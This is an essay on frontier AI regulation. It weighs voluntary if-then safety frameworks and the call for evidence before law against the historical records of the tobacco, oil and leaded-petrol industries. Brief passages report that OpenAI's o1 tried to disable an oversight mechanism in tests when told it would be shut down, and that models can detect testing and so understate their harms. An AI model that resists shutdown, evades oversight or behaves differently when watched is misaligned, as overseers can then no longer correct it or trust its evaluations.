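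Christiano thought a sufficiently competent government would regulate immediately, and that a durable, enforced global pause would reduce the risk further than company policies could. He guessed that very good policies might cut the risk tenfold, but said that a lot of risk would remain. One critic answered that lobbying governments to enforce the companies' scheme would make matters worse. The critic thought the companies had ignored established methods of risk management and invented their own, and that official backing would let them keep scaling while appearing safe.

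In 2026, Karnofsky recalled hoping that legislators would treat companies' voluntary practices as a "floor" for regulation if there was strong political will to reduce the risks of AI, though with little political will those practices might be the best anyone could get.

The argument is hard to refute because it treats the frameworks as useful preparation if a strong law passes and as better than nothing if no law does. But it assumes that the frameworks have no effect on the political will to pass a law, which critics deny. If the pledges weakened the demand for a law, they helped create the situation in which pledges were the best available option. Karnofsky cannot rule this out, and his critics have not shown that it happened.

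Some of the benefits would survive without a law. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models resist attempts to extract help with chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without its policy. That protection required work from many departments with other priorities, including the people who ran production systems and handled customer complaints, and a public goal made it easier to get them to cooperate. But such benefits last only as long as the company wants them to, and they don't extend to developers that made no commitments. Karnofsky himself wrote in his Carnegie Endowment paper that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low. By that standard, if binding rules never follow, the frameworks will have failed as preparation, whatever good they did inside particular companies.

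Even if a law follows, it might require very little. Karnofsky reported in 2026 that requiring developers to have some such policy was a substantial part of the most promising legislation so far, but that nothing had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. In his experience, policymakers care enormously about whether a measure would slow the industry, so they find it much easier to require what developers already do. He now hopes that companies will adopt more precautions that don't slow them down, and that legislators will gradually make these compulsory.

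If legislators require only what developers already do, developers can keep an expensive safeguard out of the law by not adopting it. In 2024, Karnofsky suggested a partial remedy in which safety institutes and civil society groups would publish commitments more ambitious than companies were willing to make. Legislators could then copy those commitments instead, although no company would have shown that they worked.

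### The case for waiting

In September 2024, while California's governor was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues published the best-known academic case for waiting, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argue that the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". They fear that a significant law could do more harm than good if legislators don't clearly understand the danger it is meant to address.

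The seventeen researchers think much more powerful and risky models are likely to emerge in the near future, and they want an early warning system that combines laboratory tests for dangerous capabilities with reports of actual misuse. They also want a blueprint that matches conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, with possible policy responses, so that people who disagree about how AI will develop could still agree on what to do. Transformer noted that this closely resembles an if-then commitment. The main difference is that the "then" would be a public policy instead of a company's safeguard.

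Bommasani and colleagues do not define "highly committal" or explain how high the standard of evidence should be, so a legislator cannot tell which bills would meet it. They favour more transparency, but they also want further study of which developers a transparency rule should cover and how much those developers should have to disclose. Casper and colleagues complain that the article's milestones are too vague to tell when researchers have reached them. For example, the first milestone is a taxonomy of AI's risks, and a large one already existed. Casper and colleagues worry that others could use such milestones to delay regulation.

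In July 2025 all seventeen researchers, with three new co-authors, published a much firmer successor. They acknowledge that people have sometimes used evidence-based policy to justify inaction. They recommend that policymakers require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, especially to the public, and that governments encourage testing before release and monitor harm afterwards. They also want legal protection for outside researchers, who often have to jailbreak a model to find out how easily someone could misuse it. Jailbreaking breaks the usual terms of service and can lead to a ban or a lawsuit.

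None of these measures requires proof that AI is dangerous, so the successor is close to the position of Casper and colleagues on process regulation. Casper's team also thanked Bommasani and his co-author Dawn Song for discussions.

The later article still names no trigger, although Transformer had asked supporters of evidence-based regulation for concrete ones. It observes that governments already link evidence to action in advance in fiscal, climate and disaster policy, but it leaves the relationship between evidence and action in AI to future work. The supporters have therefore endorsed the method without yet using it. Their reply to the charge is convincing on disclosure, but it gives legislators no way to tell when to stop waiting and impose restrictions.

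### The authors' ties to industry

Casper and colleagues also accuse the 2024 article of hiding conflicts of interest. They report that five of its seventeen authors, Fei-Fei Li, Joelle Pineau, Gaël Varoquaux, Ion Stoica and Percy Liang, had commercial affiliations that the article did not disclose. It listed only universities and research institutes. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had cofounded companies: World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl. Future AI regulation might affect any of these businesses. Casper and colleagues argue that a policymaker who had known about the ties might have read the article very differently.

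In October 2024 the authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the article reflected only their personal views. The note did not name the companies. The successor article comes closer to answering the complaint because it includes a proper statement of interests. It lists Li at World Labs, Stoica as executive chairman of Databricks, and Together AI among Liang's ties. It lists nothing for Pineau or Varoquaux, whose positions may have changed by then. It also lists interests that the complaint had not mentioned, such as Sanjeev Arora's part-time job at Meta and Yejin Choi's consulting work for the chipmaker Nvidia, without giving start dates.

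The complaint about disclosure was justified, and the authors later corrected most of the omissions. It's much harder to show that the ties shaped the argument. Of the companies in the complaint, only Meta is a frontier developer, and twelve of the seventeen authors were not accused of anything. The later article, which discloses its authors' interests, also calls for more regulation than the earlier one did. That would be surprising if the group had meant to protect its members' companies from the law.

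### The risk that AI adds

Casado (2024) makes another argument for waiting in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*. In a passage quoted by Casper and colleagues, he argues that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to that of existing computer systems. He thought discussion of this risk still rested largely on research questions and hypotheticals. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend studying marginal risk, and suggest internet search engines as a comparison.

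It makes sense to compare a model with a search engine, because a chatbot adds little if it repeats instructions a terrorist can already find online. Anthropic measured this difference in its tests of Claude 3, which Karnofsky quotes in his Carnegie Endowment paper. Participants who answered harmful biological questions with the help of a model without safeguards were slightly more accurate and took less time than those who had only internet search. Participants who used the model with its safeguards on did no better than those who used search.

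Thinking about marginal risk can also lead policymakers to other remedies. Someone who gets advice from a chatbot still needs materials to make a biological weapon, so stricter checks by the companies that sell them would reduce the danger with or without AI. Bommasani and his co-authors argue this in their successor article, and Karnofsky accepts that controls on DNA synthesis might stop even a well-advised attacker.

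A baseline of "existing computer systems" soon includes last year's AI. Suppose a novice with a search engine has a 2 percent chance of building a weapon, and each new generation of models adds 3 percentage points. After five generations the chance is 17 percent, though no model has added more than 3 points. A regulator who compared each model with its predecessor might never find a reason to act. Karnofsky avoids this problem by using a baseline of people who have search engines but no advanced language model.

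Casado's rule also makes it very difficult to prepare for a model that doesn't exist yet. Nobody can measure how much risk such a model would add, and Casper and colleagues note that forecasts of marginal risk will always be somewhat speculative. A conditional law could use the same measurements without this drawback. Legislators would decide in advance how large an increase in risk was too much, and until tests found an increase that large, developers would have to do little more than plan and test. Someone concerned only with marginal risk would have no reason in principle to reject such a law, though they might still object to the cost of the tests or to who sets the limit.

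### Forecasts without a track record

Arvind Narayanan, one of the seventeen authors, has a more basic objection to acting on predictions. He and Sayash Kapoor, both at Princeton, wrote *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* about researchers' estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity. Anyone can check a weather forecaster by counting how many days with a forecast 70 percent chance of rain were wet. There is no such record for human extinction. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, Narayanan and Kapoor say that "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". They think policymakers should avoid basing commitments on such estimates.

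Defenders recognise that it may be too late to act by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk. But they argue that governments have to set priorities, and don't worry much about an alien invasion, for example. This comparison has limits, because companies are deliberately building more capable AI and researchers can test each version as it is developed.

Their argument weakens the case for any law that rests on a particular probability of extinction. It weakens the case for if-then commitments much less, because those depend on what a model can do in a test. The argument is also a problem for their own claim that restrictive policies are likely to increase existential risk, which is also a prediction without past data.

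Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about these probabilities, legislators have other evidence to use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), produced by the expert group Newsom convened after his veto, counts modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with past cases as evidence alongside observed harm. Standards of evidence also vary between fields. According to the successor to the seventeen authors' article, health policy generally relies on clinical trials and observational data, while economic policy also uses theory and forecasts. A legislator who demands evidence about AI should therefore say which standard applies. A well-supported prediction could be enough under the standard used in economic policy.

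### Who would gain from a heavy law

The charge assumes that frontier developers benefit when binding law is delayed. Some opponents of regulation argue instead that heavy rules would protect large developers from competition. If so, a large developer that wanted to protect its position would have reason to push for binding law sooner.

Much of the cost of complying with a law is the same whatever the size of the company. Suppose a compliance department costs $5 million a year. That is 0.025 percent of revenue for a company earning $20 billion, but a quarter of revenue for a start-up earning $20 million. The large company might gladly accept the expense if it kept the start-up out of the market. Innes and Sam described the same motive among polluters.

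In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) explains why a law aimed only at the most advanced models may come to cover others. He expects a capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year. If the law's threshold is fixed, the models above it will soon no longer be the most advanced, and smaller companies that may be unable to comply will begin to build models that cross it.

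Rules about releasing models could also favour companies that keep their weights secret. A company that runs a dangerous model on its own computers can meet Karnofsky's condition for release by monitoring requests and blocking some of them, although this costs money. A company that publishes the weights cannot do this, so the condition would prevent it from releasing the model. In his Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky saw a case for such a rule but left open whether the extra safety would justify losing the benefits of open models.

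Legislators can protect small companies by exempting them, as Anthropic's proposal for a federal law does by setting minimum levels of revenue and research spending. Ball would also base regulation on the company instead of the model. But a small company's model could be as dangerous as a large one's, and Ball's own figures suggest that small companies would not be far behind. Legislators would have to choose between burdening small companies and leaving a gap in the law.

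A large developer also has to weigh the cost of complying with a law against the gain from weaker competition. If compliance cost it $100 million and the loss of competitors brought in $60 million, it would be better off without the law, even though its competitors suffered more. Large developers are most likely to benefit overall from a law that requires a lot of paperwork from everyone. They have much less to gain from a law that delays the release of dangerous models, because they will probably be the first to build them.

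a16z, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, where Casado is a partner, makes a slightly different claim in the notes to a podcast with him. There the complaint is that regulatory uncertainty already favours well-resourced incumbents over start-ups and discourages open-source releases. Uncertainty is a poor argument for postponement, however. A start-up that doesn't know what the rules will be could benefit from a clear and modest law more than from another few years of debate.

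The firm also has an interest in the matter, since it invests in start-ups. Fortune (2024) reported Casado as saying that, as a venture capitalist, he clearly had a bias and should not drive the conversation, although he had been driving it in the case of SB 1047. He hoped that academics and technologists would inform policymakers in future. If a heavy law would mainly hurt start-ups, investors like him gain from postponing it, so the suspicion of self-interest would fall on them and perhaps less on frontier developers.

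Ball wants to avoid both a central regulator, which he thinks would adapt too slowly, and the present lack of specific rules. Under his plan, the government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that chose to join and met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would then be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball accepts that frontier companies pose unique risks, but his plan would give up some of the legal pressure that Wildeford hoped would make voluntary commitments count. If a certified developer's model helped a customer commit a crime, the developer could no longer face a negligence suit over that misuse, and the private body's standard would have to replace the court's.

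Developers' lobbying is one way to test the argument about incumbents. Large developers that wanted a law to keep out competitors would support demanding bills and oppose exemptions for small companies. If they wanted delay, they would fight even bills that applied only to them.

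## The tobacco and climate record

For more than forty years, American cigarette manufacturers told the public that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer and that the question needed more research. Oil companies later said much the same about climate change. Casper and colleagues see a "Deny and Delay Playbook" in both campaigns and ask readers to guess which of three quotations comes from the debate over AI. The quotations use very similar wording, but honest people also ask for more research. The cigarette companies' request was dishonest because they knew more than they admitted and paid for studies that would help their case.

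### From the Plaza Hotel to the courts

On 14 December 1953, Paul Hahn, president of American Tobacco, brought the heads of the largest American cigarette companies to the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss research linking smoking to lung cancer. They met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, which later ran the research committee they set up, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. In a memo the next day, quoted in PBS's *A Council of War*, the firm recorded that the executives wanted a campaign that was "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature". Another memo, from 24 December, calls the link with cancer "a serious problem of public relations".

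The 2024 review *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that the firm's head, John W. Hill, persuaded the executives that they would do better to fund science than to shun it. Research could give the remaining sceptics a larger voice and keep the question looking unsettled. The executives also agreed not to compete on safety. None would claim that a filter or a longer cigarette made a brand less likely to cause "you-know-what", a phrase from a planning memo quoted in the federal appeals ruling *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (D.C. Circuit, 2009). As long as they all kept to this, no company could win customers by admitting that its rivals' cigarettes were dangerous.

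On 4 January 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". They ran the full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, aiming to reach an estimated 43 million Americans, according to lawsuit papers quoted in the archived document *TIRC Announced*. The statement set out what the D.C. Circuit calls the "open question" position, which held that smoking was not a proven cause of lung cancer, that cigarettes did not injure health, and that scientists needed to do more research.

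Part of this was defensible at the time. Kessler (2006), the trial judge in the same case, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, found that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964 but had not yet produced a scientific consensus, so a careful scientist could have said in 1954 that smoking was not proven to cause cancer. But Kessler also found that the companies recognised the link in their internal documents while their joint campaign denied it. PBS reports that in July 1963 Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, concluded that the Surgeon General's forthcoming report on smoking would very probably show that cigarettes caused cancer.

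In Kessler's view, the 1964 Surgeon General's report represented a consensus that smoking causes disease. The companies kept calling the question open. An unsigned Brown & Williamson proposal from 1969 contains the industry's most quoted sentence, which begins "Doubt is our product". SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* describes it as a plan to add defensive text to cigarette advertisements. The proposal's author also thought a public controversy would give the company a chance to present "the real facts". The document shows that someone at one company wanted to manufacture doubt, but it doesn't mention research or legislation.

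A 1972 memo by Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, is better evidence of a common plan. He told the institute's president that the industry had followed a single "holding strategy" for nearly twenty years, which meant "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". SourceWatch takes this passage from Kessler's opinion.

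The companies spent heavily to promote that doubt. Their research committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, funded "special projects" to produce favourable results and witnesses for lawsuits. Discover's *Seven Days to Go* quotes Kessler as writing that the industry's lawyers told scientists which research they should and should not undertake. When secondhand smoke became a threat to the industry, the companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research to fund studies that would appear independent. Internal documents show that the companies feared what their own research on secondhand smoke might find.

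American regulation began in 1966, twelve years after the Frank Statement but only two after the scientific consensus. Each packet had to carry a single line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the companies had lobbied for that line in place of a stronger warning. They also fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every packet. The weaker federal rule then pre-empted the states' efforts.

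A 1989 planning document for a major UK-based tobacco company shows that companies knew their voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing were ineffective. They promoted these agreements to prevent mandatory regulation and gain credibility with governments, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 2025 article on tobacco control. Researchers found that many children still saw British companies' tobacco marketing after the companies had agreed to restrict it. These agreements are a closer parallel to the charge against safety frameworks than the famous line about doubt, because the industry used them to forestall a law.

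The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999. After a nine-month trial with almost 14,000 exhibits, Judge Gladys Kessler found in 2006 that they had defrauded smokers. For instance, they had falsely denied that smoking was harmful and that nicotine was addictive, and had suppressed research. But she ruled that the government had not proved its claim that the companies could have made less hazardous cigarettes and deliberately chose not to sell them. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of her judgment in 2009.

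The government had to prove only that a scheme to defraud consumers existed, so the judgment does not establish that the campaign delayed any law. Panzer's memo and the 1989 document suggest that delay was one of its purposes. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, a study of the industry's presence at scientific events, concludes that the disinformation led to significant delays in addressing tobacco's harm. Nobody can say exactly how many years the companies gained, since legislators might have been slow to restrict such a popular product anyway.

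### What oil companies knew about the climate

In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, from the Stanford Research Institute warned that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. In 1980 the association published a booklet, *Two Energy Futures*, that promoted expanding fossil fuels and played down the risks to the climate. Six months earlier, the engineer John Laurmann had told an industry task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt", according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

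Exxon's own projections are stronger evidence than a warning, which people can hear without believing. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes collected the known global warming projections that the company's scientists documented between 1977 and 2003 and compared them with later temperatures. Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections were accurate, and the average projected warming was about 0.2 degrees Celsius per decade. Meanwhile, the company publicly described climate projections as uncertain or speculative.

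Exxon could not have known in 1980 how accurate its projections would prove. The California report calls the industry's internal evidence "conclusive" in one place and its predictions "speculative" in another, and "speculative" seems fairer for 1980. But Exxon's position was contradictory even without hindsight, because its results matched those of independent researchers and it still encouraged the public to distrust this kind of work.

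The Global Climate Coalition, a lobbying group of oil, coal, car and other companies, formed in 1989, a year after governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It told legislators and journalists that the role of greenhouse gases was not well understood. In 1995 the coalition's scientific advisers wrote that the basic science of the greenhouse effect, and the potential for human emissions to affect the climate, could not be denied. They also wrote a section explaining that they found the main contrarian theories unconvincing, but the coalition had it removed before approving the document. The advisers were uncertain how much warming would occur, so the coalition could have raised honest doubts about that.

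In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan to recruit and train scientists who would stress uncertainty to journalists and the public. The plan's definition of victory included average citizens recognising the uncertainties in climate science. The draft alone doesn't prove that anyone funded the plan or carried it out. In 2007 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, accused 43 organisations of confusing the public about climate science and reported that ExxonMobil had given them nearly $16 million between 1998 and 2005. Some of that money may have paid for unrelated work.

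### Four tests for an industry that asks for more research

These histories suggest four tests of whether an industry is asking for research in order to delay regulation. The tests give a clearer result for tobacco than for oil, partly because a court examined the cigarette companies' files and heard their defence.

| Test | Cigarette companies | Oil companies |
|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge contradicted public statements | Yes, as a court found from internal documents | Yes for Exxon and the Global Climate Coalition, on archived documents |
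| The industry paid for doubt | Yes, through "special projects" and research bodies it controlled | Probably, given ExxonMobil's grants and the 1998 plan |
| The standard of proof moved as evidence grew | Very likely, since the "open question" position outlasted the consensus of 1964 | Likely, but harder to date |
| The industry fought measures that would have produced evidence | It suppressed research and opposed stronger warnings | These documents do not show it |

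The documents can't directly prove that the standard of proof moved, because neither industry said what would count as proof. But the cigarette companies gave the same answer in 1954, when the science was unsettled, as they did for decades after 1964, when it was settled. If any evidence could have changed their public position, the 1964 Surgeon General's report should have.

The last test also needs care, because suppressing a study is different from opposing a law that would require one, and the tobacco findings are mostly about suppression. Warnings on cigarette packets tell smokers about existing evidence but don't produce new evidence. The oil record is even counterevidence to some extent, since Exxon did serious climate research and published some of it.

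### How AI developers compare

Frontier AI developers have published warnings about their own products that cigarette companies would not have published about theirs. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need stricter safeguards. OpenAI also disclosed that its o1 model tried to disable an oversight mechanism in 5 percent of tests where testers indicated that it would be shut down. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* draws on all these disclosures.

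Tobacco companies promoted low-tar cigarettes to worried smokers as less harmful. By the early 1970s they knew that smokers made up for the missing nicotine by inhaling more deeply, smoking more or covering the ventilation holes with their fingers. A low tar rating therefore didn't reduce the amount of tar people inhaled, and for some time the companies understood this better than regulators did. AI tests have a comparable weakness, because models can often detect that someone is testing them, so the results may understate the harm they could do in use. But the California report described this problem in June 2025 from published research, without a lawsuit to reveal it.

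Public warnings do not rule out private deception. A developer could publish one alarming result and withhold a worse one, or warn researchers while reassuring legislators. A company would be issuing the equivalent of the Frank Statement if it told a legislature the danger was speculative when its own unpublished tests suggested otherwise.

If AI companies had misled the public as cigarette companies did, outsiders would probably not know yet. Whistleblowers and lawsuits revealed what cigarette companies had known, and the first research based on the industry's internal documents appeared in 1995, more than forty years after the Plaza Hotel meeting. Anyone who had applied the same tests to those companies in 1965 would have found little evidence. The lack of similar documents from AI companies is therefore weak evidence of their honesty.

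Large technology companies fund or employ many of the people who study AI, but funding alone does not show that they are paying for doubt as the tobacco industry did. Cigarette companies and their lawyers commissioned particular results, and the companies withheld their findings on nicotine. AI developers also pay for and publish research that makes their own models look dangerous, such as Anthropic's trial of whether its models could help novices make weapons.

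Most of the people who call the dangers of AI unproven are also not frontier developers. The ones Casper and colleagues quote are politicians, academics, a senior adviser at a Stanford University centre and an investor. One of the academics was also an executive at Meta, a real link to a developer but a slight one compared with a research council that an industry created and staffed with its own executives.

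It is harder to tell whether developers have moved the standard of proof. A developer that writes down a threshold commits in advance to a finding that should change its behaviour, which the cigarette companies never did. Anyone can then compare one version of the framework with the next. Where developers have weakened their promises to pause, they have changed what they will do after finding a danger, not how much evidence they require that it exists. This makes the resemblance to tobacco weaker, though the public may be no safer.

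AI developers look more like the tobacco and fossil fuel industries on measures that would produce evidence. A 2024 index of fourteen major developers gave them average scores of 31 percent for openness about how they reduced risks and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects on society. Low scores show that companies disclose little, perhaps for commercial or security reasons. To meet the test, they would also have to resist attempts to make them disclose more, so their lobbying on disclosure bills is better evidence than the index.

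### When warnings serve the same purpose

The developers' warnings are the main difference between AI and tobacco, but some critics see them as another way to avoid regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this argument in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that studies automated decision-making. He argues that AI executives draw attention to possible catastrophes to make the harms their products already cause seem small, and that this lets them present themselves as the only people able to control such dangerous machines.

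In early 2023, European politicians negotiating the AI Act were discussing problems such as discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. That March, Elon Musk and some other executives signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them kept to it. In May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic backed a statement about the risk of extinction. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its words and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months after that, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

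Kayser-Bril contrasts this with other industries. Nuclear power companies, which really could cause a catastrophe, always played the risk down. Technology companies still ask for more research when it suits them. In a March 2026 case over whether social media is addictive, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, also develop frontier AI. A company can evidently use the old argument that the evidence is too weak for one product while warning of disaster from another.

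The sequence of events fits Kayser-Bril's theory but doesn't prove it. He offers no internal document describing such a strategy, and he thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story's power than that they secretly agreed on a plan. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group critical of the companies, organised the March letter, so it wasn't simply an industry initiative. Von der Leyen might also have favoured a lighter law because she feared that Europe would fall behind. Kayser-Bril says the executives relied more on images from films than on facts, but the test results that developers have since published are specific claims that other researchers can check.

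His argument and the complaint against evidence-first policy can both be right about different laws, even though he accuses the industry of exaggerating danger and the other critics accuse it of demanding proof of danger. Talk of a future catastrophe may weaken support for a rule on biased hiring software today, while a demand for proof delays a rule on the catastrophe itself. If-then commitments could help a company resist both kinds of rule. Suppose a developer publishes a framework that covers only biological weapons and large cyberattacks. It can show this safety document to legislators who are worried about discrimination, even though the document doesn't address discrimination. As long as its models remain below the thresholds, it can also say that costly safeguards aren't needed yet.

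Warnings also create a risk for the industry that doubt does not. If a developer says its next model could help someone build a weapon, legislators can quote that statement in support of a law, and a victim's lawyer can quote it in court. The cigarette companies' lawyers went to great lengths to prevent such records. A developer that wanted only to escape regulation would take a considerable risk by creating them, and would benefit only if officials responded with pledges instead of binding rules.

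### The California report's case for early disclosure

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses the history of the tobacco and oil industries to argue for early transparency, but explicitly declines to accuse AI companies of the same motives. The working group notes that many developers have called for transparency and published safety frameworks, and adds that it is too early to know whether they will be held to account for what they say. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer, and Fei-Fei Li, a co-lead, had both asked for a high standard of evidence in 2024, but in this report they used the tobacco record to argue for disclosure before the evidence was complete.

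The report looks for moments when a rule could have changed what followed. For tobacco, it points to the years when companies were privately confirming the dangers while publicly disputing them. For oil, it argues that independent assessment could have given policymakers better evidence while they still had time to act cheaply. It cites the Stern Review, a British government study that estimated that cutting greenhouse gas emissions would cost about 1 percent of global output a year, compared with long-term losses of at least 5 percent a year from failing to act. Such a comparison is much harder for AI because experts still disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are.

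The report's third main case is the internet, whose designers assumed a small and trusted community of users. Researchers were warning about weak security in 1976. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program to count the machines on the network, but it got out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. Morris was convicted, but the weaknesses remained and became harder to fix as the network grew. No company had to lie for this to happen, so the case supports early action even if AI developers are sincere.

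These cases are limited as a guide to policy because the early warnings in all of them were right. A working group that picked only such cases would always conclude that governments should act sooner. To estimate how often early action is a mistake, it would also need some false alarms. The report includes three brief examples of successful regulation (pesticides, building codes and seat belts) to show that industries can prosper under detailed rules. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars in 1968 despite opposition from carmakers. These examples are evidence against the fear that rules will ruin an industry, but none of them involves a danger that turned out not to exist.

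This weakness matters less for disclosure than it would for a ban, since a false alarm would mean some paperwork for developers and perhaps the loss of some trade secrets. The report also argues that openness can protect companies. Cigarette manufacturers kept their secrets for decades, and a 1998 settlement then required them to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. An AI company that had published its safety practices and let outsiders verify them would be in a better position if someone sued it.

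It is unclear whether disclosure would have changed the history of tobacco or oil. Doctors had already published strong evidence against smoking by the mid-1950s, and independent scientists were making much the same climate projections as Exxon. Opening the companies' files would mainly have made their denials harder to believe. AI developers control more of the evidence than either industry did, because they may be the only people who can test a model before its release. The argument for requiring them to disclose their findings is therefore stronger than the history of tobacco and oil suggests.

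The California report acknowledges that publication isn't enough and calls for independent experts to check what companies claim. The tobacco industry's research council shows why this is needed. It issued annual reports, newsletters and press releases, and a rule requiring cigarette companies to publish research could have produced more material like this. Someone outside the industry had to see which studies the lawyers had chosen and which results the companies had withheld to discover what was wrong with the council's work.

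## The chemical industry record

If-then commitments are much older than AI. In 1925 a doctor speaking for the makers of leaded petrol promised that they would stop selling it if anyone showed that it was dangerous. They did not stop, and by the early 1970s American drivers were burning more than 270,000 tons of lead a year. In 1975 DuPont made a similar promise about the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, and in 1988 it announced that it would keep that promise.

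### Leaded petrol

Tetraethyl lead stops car engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. After workers died of lead poisoning at plants in New Jersey and Ohio, the makers suspended sales on 5 May 1925. Two weeks later the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, brought companies, trade unions and doctors together to consider whether the fuel endangered the public. He told them at the start that no federal law would let his service control the fuel even if it proved harmful.

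*Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) quotes the conference proceedings, in which several public health experts called for restrictions. Robert Kehoe, a doctor whom General Motors had hired the year before, answered that if they could show that "an actual hazard exists", distribution of leaded petrol "will be discontinued from that moment". He added that nobody should discard such a useful product on the basis of opinion. A New York doctor, de M. Touart, proposed the opposite rule, that the companies withhold the fuel until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous, but he persuaded few people.

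Kehoe did not say what would count as showing a hazard, who would judge it or how long the work should take. Most of the data at the conference came from the companies or from government studies they had sponsored. The critics won a committee of seven experts paid entirely from public funds. In January 1926 it found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel if proper regulations controlled its use. But it warned that longer experience might reveal slow poisoning, and said the investigation must not lapse.

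The Public Health Service let it lapse and took Kehoe's advice that the industry should pay for any further studies. Sales resumed in June 1926. The industry built Kehoe a laboratory, paid almost all of his salary and financed most of his research. In 1966 he told a Senate subcommittee that this laboratory had done most of the research on lead in the general population. Kehoe had also announced the condition for stopping sales, so he was producing most of the evidence on whether his own condition had been met.

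Kehoe also set the threshold, estimating that people could safely breathe air containing about 100 micrograms of lead per cubic metre. City air in the 1960s contained about 1 microgram, a hundredth of his limit. Clair Patterson, a geochemist, estimated that the natural level was 0.0005 micrograms, which meant that city air contained about 2,000 times the natural amount. Kehoe had assumed that the lead in ordinary Americans' bodies was natural and harmless, but Patterson calculated that they carried at least 100 times the natural amount.

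Nriagu believes that Kehoe's position held off controls on lead in the environment for nearly four decades. The effect of the promise is hard to separate from everything else that favoured the companies. Nriagu says a permanent ban was the most likely form of control before Kehoe spoke, but also calls the outcome "preordained", given the money at stake and the public's faith in the car. The committee's finding might have been enough to restart sales without the promise.

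Nriagu's account is more persuasive on who bore the risk under the promise, an argument he takes from the historian Alan Loeb. If lead turned out to be harmless, the companies would have been right to keep selling it, but if it was harmful, the public would breathe the fumes for the many years that proof would take. The companies could also treat any remaining doubt as a reason to continue. In 1975 J. F. Cole, a defender of leaded petrol, accepted that people were ignorant of effects they could not yet measure, and called this "a reason for continued research but not a reason for stringent restrictions".

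### A law that required evidence before tests

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 so that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could find out which chemicals were dangerous and control them. Before requiring a company to test a chemical, the agency generally had to find that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" and that there was too little information to judge its effects, according to EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 4*. But if nobody had studied a chemical, the agency had little basis for finding that it might pose such a risk. The agency could also require tests without evidence of danger if a chemical was produced in large quantities, but it then had to establish how much of the chemical people or the environment were exposed to.

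The burden was only partly circular. When chemical manufacturers challenged one of EPA's testing rules, a federal court held that the agency needed less evidence to require a test than to restrict a chemical, but more than "a mere hunch", according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA*. The process was still too slow and expensive to use often. Stephenson (2006), in *Chemical Regulation*, told the Senate on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when its reviews began. That is about 0.3 percent.

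New chemicals posed a similar problem. Companies did not have to test them before submitting them for review unless an EPA rule required it, and GAO reported in 2005 that companies generally did not test voluntarily. EPA instead estimated a new chemical's toxicity by comparing it with similar molecules. Companies had a reason to avoid testing, since a worrying result might give EPA grounds to demand more tests.

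Even good evidence of harm was sometimes not enough to restrict a chemical. By 2009 EPA had used the Act to restrict only five existing chemicals, according to GAO. EPA's 1989 rule would have phased out most uses of asbestos, a known cause of lung cancer, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 1991 because it lacked "substantial evidence". Although nobody seriously doubted that asbestos was dangerous, the agency had failed to justify its particular remedy under a law that required it to choose the least burdensome one. Legislators who ask for proof of harm may therefore be asking for the easier part of what regulators will have to prove.

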